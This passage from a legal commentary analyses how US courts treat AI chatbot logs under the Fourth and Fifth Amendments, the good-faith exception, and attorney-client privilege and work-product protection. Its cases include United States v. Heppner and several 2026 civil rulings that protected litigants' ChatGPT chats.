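When the Ninth Circuit rejected the seizure argument in *Rosenow*, it also noted that the government could not see the data without further legal process, and that the user had accepted terms of use that allowed the companies to honour preservation requests. Relying on the terms of use has the same weakness as other arguments based on privacy policies.

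The argument is harder to make against Wang's order, which preserved evidence for private parties. Civil litigants have long had to keep relevant records about other people, and a hospital that saves patients' files because someone has sued it has not obviously seized the patients' papers. Still, a judge is part of the government, and the Fourth Amendment covers seizures outside criminal investigations. The Supreme Court held this in *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), where deputy sheriffs had stood by while a landlord's workers towed away a family's mobile home.

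The best reply is that the order covered a very large number of people who had not been accused of anything, including many who had asked OpenAI to delete their chats. Stein inferred that some users delete chats to hide infringement, but that is no reason to suspect any particular user. Even so, a court would probably judge the order by the looser standard for civil document demands, and no court is known to have treated such an order as a seizure.

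One ChatGPT user who tried to intervene compared the order to a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison, pointing out that the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency. She also refused to let users join the case, so the people whose deleted chats OpenAI was keeping had to rely on OpenAI to object for them.

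## Contesting the use of chat logs: suppression and privilege

A provider can object to a government demand before it hands over any chats. It can challenge a warrant as invalid, and the Stored Communications Act lets it ask a judge to cancel or narrow a 2703(d) order that is unusually large or burdensome. A user can object at that stage only if he knows about the demand, as Richard Kim did. Even then, federal courts generally expect a suspect to challenge a warrant after the search.

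Most people get their first real chance to contest the use of their chat logs after prosecutors charge them, by filing a motion to suppress. The defendant must show that the government violated his own rights. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that two passengers could not challenge the search of a car that belonged to someone else. For the same reason, a defendant generally cannot exclude incriminating chats that police took from a friend's account, even without a warrant.

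When a court suppresses chat logs, it usually also excludes evidence that police found through them. In *Chatrie*, according to Justice Alito's Supreme Court dissent, this could include a gun matching the one used in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in cash in bands bearing the teller's signature, and Chatrie's confession. But prosecutors may use excluded evidence to contradict a defendant who testifies. And if police lawfully found the same conversation on the defendant's phone, excluding the provider's copy achieves very little.

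### The good-faith exception

The exclusionary rule exists to discourage police misconduct, so the Supreme Court does not apply it when officers had good reason to think they were acting lawfully. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police searched for drugs with a judge-signed warrant, but courts later found that the affidavit supporting it did not show probable cause. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, reasoning that exclusion would not deter officers who had reasonably relied on the judge's approval.

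*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) extended the good-faith exception to officers who rely on a statute. Illinois law let police inspect licensed car-parts dealers without a warrant, and a Chicago detective found three stolen cars during one such inspection. A federal court struck down the law the next day. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible unless legislators had wholly abandoned their duty to pass constitutional laws, or a reasonable officer should have known that the law was invalid.

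*Krull* matters for chat logs because officers seeking them can rely on the Stored Communications Act in the same way. When the Sixth Circuit struck down part of the Act in *Warshak*, it still let prosecutors use the emails because agents had relied on the Act in good faith. After Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court, the Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2019 for the same reason.

Chatrie, whose case is back before the Fourth Circuit, may be next. He had asked the justices to narrow the good-faith exception, but they declined to consider doing so. Justice Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Fourth Circuit could consider good faith again, "gleaning anything it thinks relevant" from the decision. She added that *Leon* itself allows judges to settle the constitutional question first, so that officers and magistrates know the rule in future cases.

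Alito expected Chatrie to lose again, because a majority of the Fourth Circuit's judges had already found good faith and nothing in Kagan's opinion cast doubt on their reasons. He argued that even if the warrant was defective, it would be "nearly impossible" to show that the officers should have known better, because the Court had never explained how to write a valid one for this kind of data. He is probably right about Chatrie, but his argument depends on the lack of earlier guidance, and *Chatrie* now provides some.

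*Leon* lists four situations in which officers cannot rely on a warrant:

- The officer swore to something he knew was false, or recklessly ignored whether it was true. An affidavit might quote a suspect's prompt about poison, for example, and leave out the next line, in which he explains that it is for a novel. Courts treat a misleading omission much like a false statement.
- The magistrate approved the application without really judging it.
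- The affidavit was "bare bones", for example because it said only that the suspect was a fraudster with a ChatGPT account.
- The warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would trust it, such as one that did not describe what to seize.

The good-faith exception does not excuse officers who ignore the warrant's limits. If the warrant covers chats from March to May, they cannot claim that a judge approved their reading of chats from three years earlier.

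An officer who got chat text with a subpoena today would have a weaker good-faith argument than the agents in *Warshak*. He could cite the Act, but he would also have to explain why he had not taken *Chatrie* as a warning or, in the Sixth Circuit, followed *Warshak*. Some state courts are stricter. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the good-faith exception under the state constitution in 1991.

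### How prosecutors got Heppner's chats

Even with a valid warrant, prosecutors may be barred from using a conversation with a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial, is weaker because an opponent with a substantial need for the facts can sometimes get them.

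The leading case on chatbots concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home with a warrant and seized documents and devices, including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, and knowing he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers claimed that the reports were privileged, and the government agreed not to read them until the judge ruled on the claim.

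Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled for the government. On attorney-client privilege he had three grounds:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the claim, because the privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, the company collected prompts and replies, used them for training, and could disclose data to third parties including "governmental regulatory authorities".
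3. Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, which itself says that it cannot give formal legal advice.

Heppner later shared the reports with his lawyers, but Rakoff held that this could not make them privileged. Heppner's lawyers also said that he had typed in things they had told him, but Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

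Rakoff held that work-product protection exists mainly to shield a lawyer's thinking. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the reports affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs the exchange of evidence before trial, generally lets a defendant withhold documents he made while preparing his defence. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the reports with a warrant, which Heppner did not challenge. Prosecutors may therefore be able to seize a document that they could not make the defendant hand over under the rule.

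### Rulings that protect a litigant's chats

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) protected another user's chats in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, a federal case in Michigan. Sohyon Warner, who represented herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the companies she was suing wanted everything about her use of AI. Patti refused, mainly because they had asked after the deadline. He added that the material was work product in any case. He called chatbots "tools, not persons" and said Warner had not waived the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

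In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) reached a similar result in Colorado and explained why *Heppner* did not control. The federal civil rules protect material prepared by "a party", not only by a lawyer. Someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate, so the separation that existed between Heppner and his lawyers does not arise. But Braswell required the plaintiff, Archie Morgan, to name the AI tool he had used, because he appeared to have given it V2X's confidential documents.

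In June, two state judges followed these rulings. Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies that a self-represented defendant had used in the case. In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company that had lawyers, according to Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*. But he read the chats privately and ordered the company to produce some pages that were not work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

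| Case | Who used the chatbot | Who wanted the chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Federal prosecutors, who had already seized them | No protection |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The companies she was suing | Protected, as an alternative ground |
| *Morgan* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The company he was suing | Protected, except the tool's name |
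| *Tate* (Texas) | A company with lawyers | Its opponents in a business dispute | Protected, except some pages |
| *Assini* | A defendant without a lawyer | Plaintiffs, who had subpoenaed OpenAI | Protected |

Lee and colleagues write that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner* because Heppner was acting apart from his lawyers. This does not fit *Warner*, in which Patti did not mention *Heppner*, and it is an awkward explanation for the Texas case, because that company had lawyers too. The wording of the rules is a better explanation. Texas, like the federal civil rules, protects material prepared "by or for a party", which covers a client working alone. Rakoff applied the Second Circuit's narrower version and rejected an earlier New York decision that had read it more broadly.

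The rulings also conflict less than they seem to. Rakoff found a waiver of attorney-client privilege, but he held that work-product protection had never existed, so he did not need to decide Patti's question of whether a user gives up that protection by using a chatbot. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends *Heppner*, mistakenly describes it as finding that Heppner had waived both protections by typing into Claude.

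Heppner might have had a stronger privilege claim if a lawyer had directed him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that Claude could then "arguably" have worked like an accountant or other professional whom a lawyer brings in to help advise a client. A business account whose contract forbids training and restricts disclosure would make the chats more confidential, which was a separate part of his reasoning, but it would not make Claude a lawyer. According to a commentary published in the National Law Review soon after *Heppner*, no court had ruled on a client who used a business account at a lawyer's direction, and no such ruling has been found since.

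### Confidentiality and what is "truly shared"

Rakoff's second ground relied on a company's policy. It sounds like the argument the government lost four months later in *Chatrie*, when the majority found that Google's users had not "truly shared" their data.

Both decisions can be right because the two tests serve different purposes. Privilege permanently keeps relevant evidence out of court, so judges interpret it narrowly and the person claiming it has to prove every element. Sharing the communication with almost any outsider can destroy the privilege. The Fourth Amendment usually only requires police to convince a judge before they search. If a woman emails her sister to admit setting a fire, police need a warrant under *Warshak* to get the email from the provider. Once they have the warrant, prosecutors can read the email to the jury, because no privilege covers communications between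 sisters.

A finding that a chat was not confidential does not mean police could have taken it without a warrant. Heppner's case did not raise that question, since agents took the documents from his home with a warrant. A prosecutor who cited the case to justify a subpoena for chats would be relying on it for something Rakoff did not decide.

Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy is the weakest part of the ruling. People send their lawyers privileged emails through companies whose terms also allow disclosure to the authorities, and under New York law a message does not lose its privilege merely because the people who deliver it can read it. Rakoff could reasonably reply that Anthropic was more than a carrier because Heppner was consulting its product, but that argument depends on Claude's role in the conversation, not on the privacy policy. Rakoff also relied on Judge Stein's remark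 that users had disclosed their chats voluntarily, but Stein made it in a civil discovery dispute in the OpenAI copyright case. Anthropic has since narrowed its clause on official requests, so the privacy-policy argument would be harder to make about a chat from late 2026.

Braswell cited two Fourth Amendment cases, *Warshak* and *Carpenter*, to show that storing information with a company does not eliminate all privacy in it, while acknowledging that the Fourth Amendment is a different framework. Her comparison works fairly well for work product, where the question is whether an opponent is likely to see the material. It would be less useful for attorney-client privilege, because a user can strongly expect police to stay out of his chats even if he wasn't talking to a lawyer.

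### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. It rarely protects chat logs, because nobody forced the user to type them. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to demand tax papers from the lawyers of people under investigation, reasoning that nobody had compelled the taxpayers to create the papers. When OpenAI answers a warrant, the user is not compelled to hand anything over either.

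The Fifth Amendment argument is stronger if a grand jury subpoenas the user himself. By producing "all chats about the warehouse fire", he would admit that such chats exist, that he has them and that they are his. Under *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the privilege covers such admissions when the government does not already know what documents the person has. If it does know, it learns almost nothing new when he hands them over, and the protection usually disappears. Investigators can avoid the problem by getting the chats from the provider.

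The Fifth Amendment also lets a defendant refuse to testify, but that may not help him much once the jury has seen his chats. Prosecutors can generally introduce a defendant's own statements despite the rule against hearsay. If he asked a chatbot how long a body takes to decompose because he was writing a crime novel, he may have to testify to that and face cross-examination unless he can prove it with a draft or a witness.
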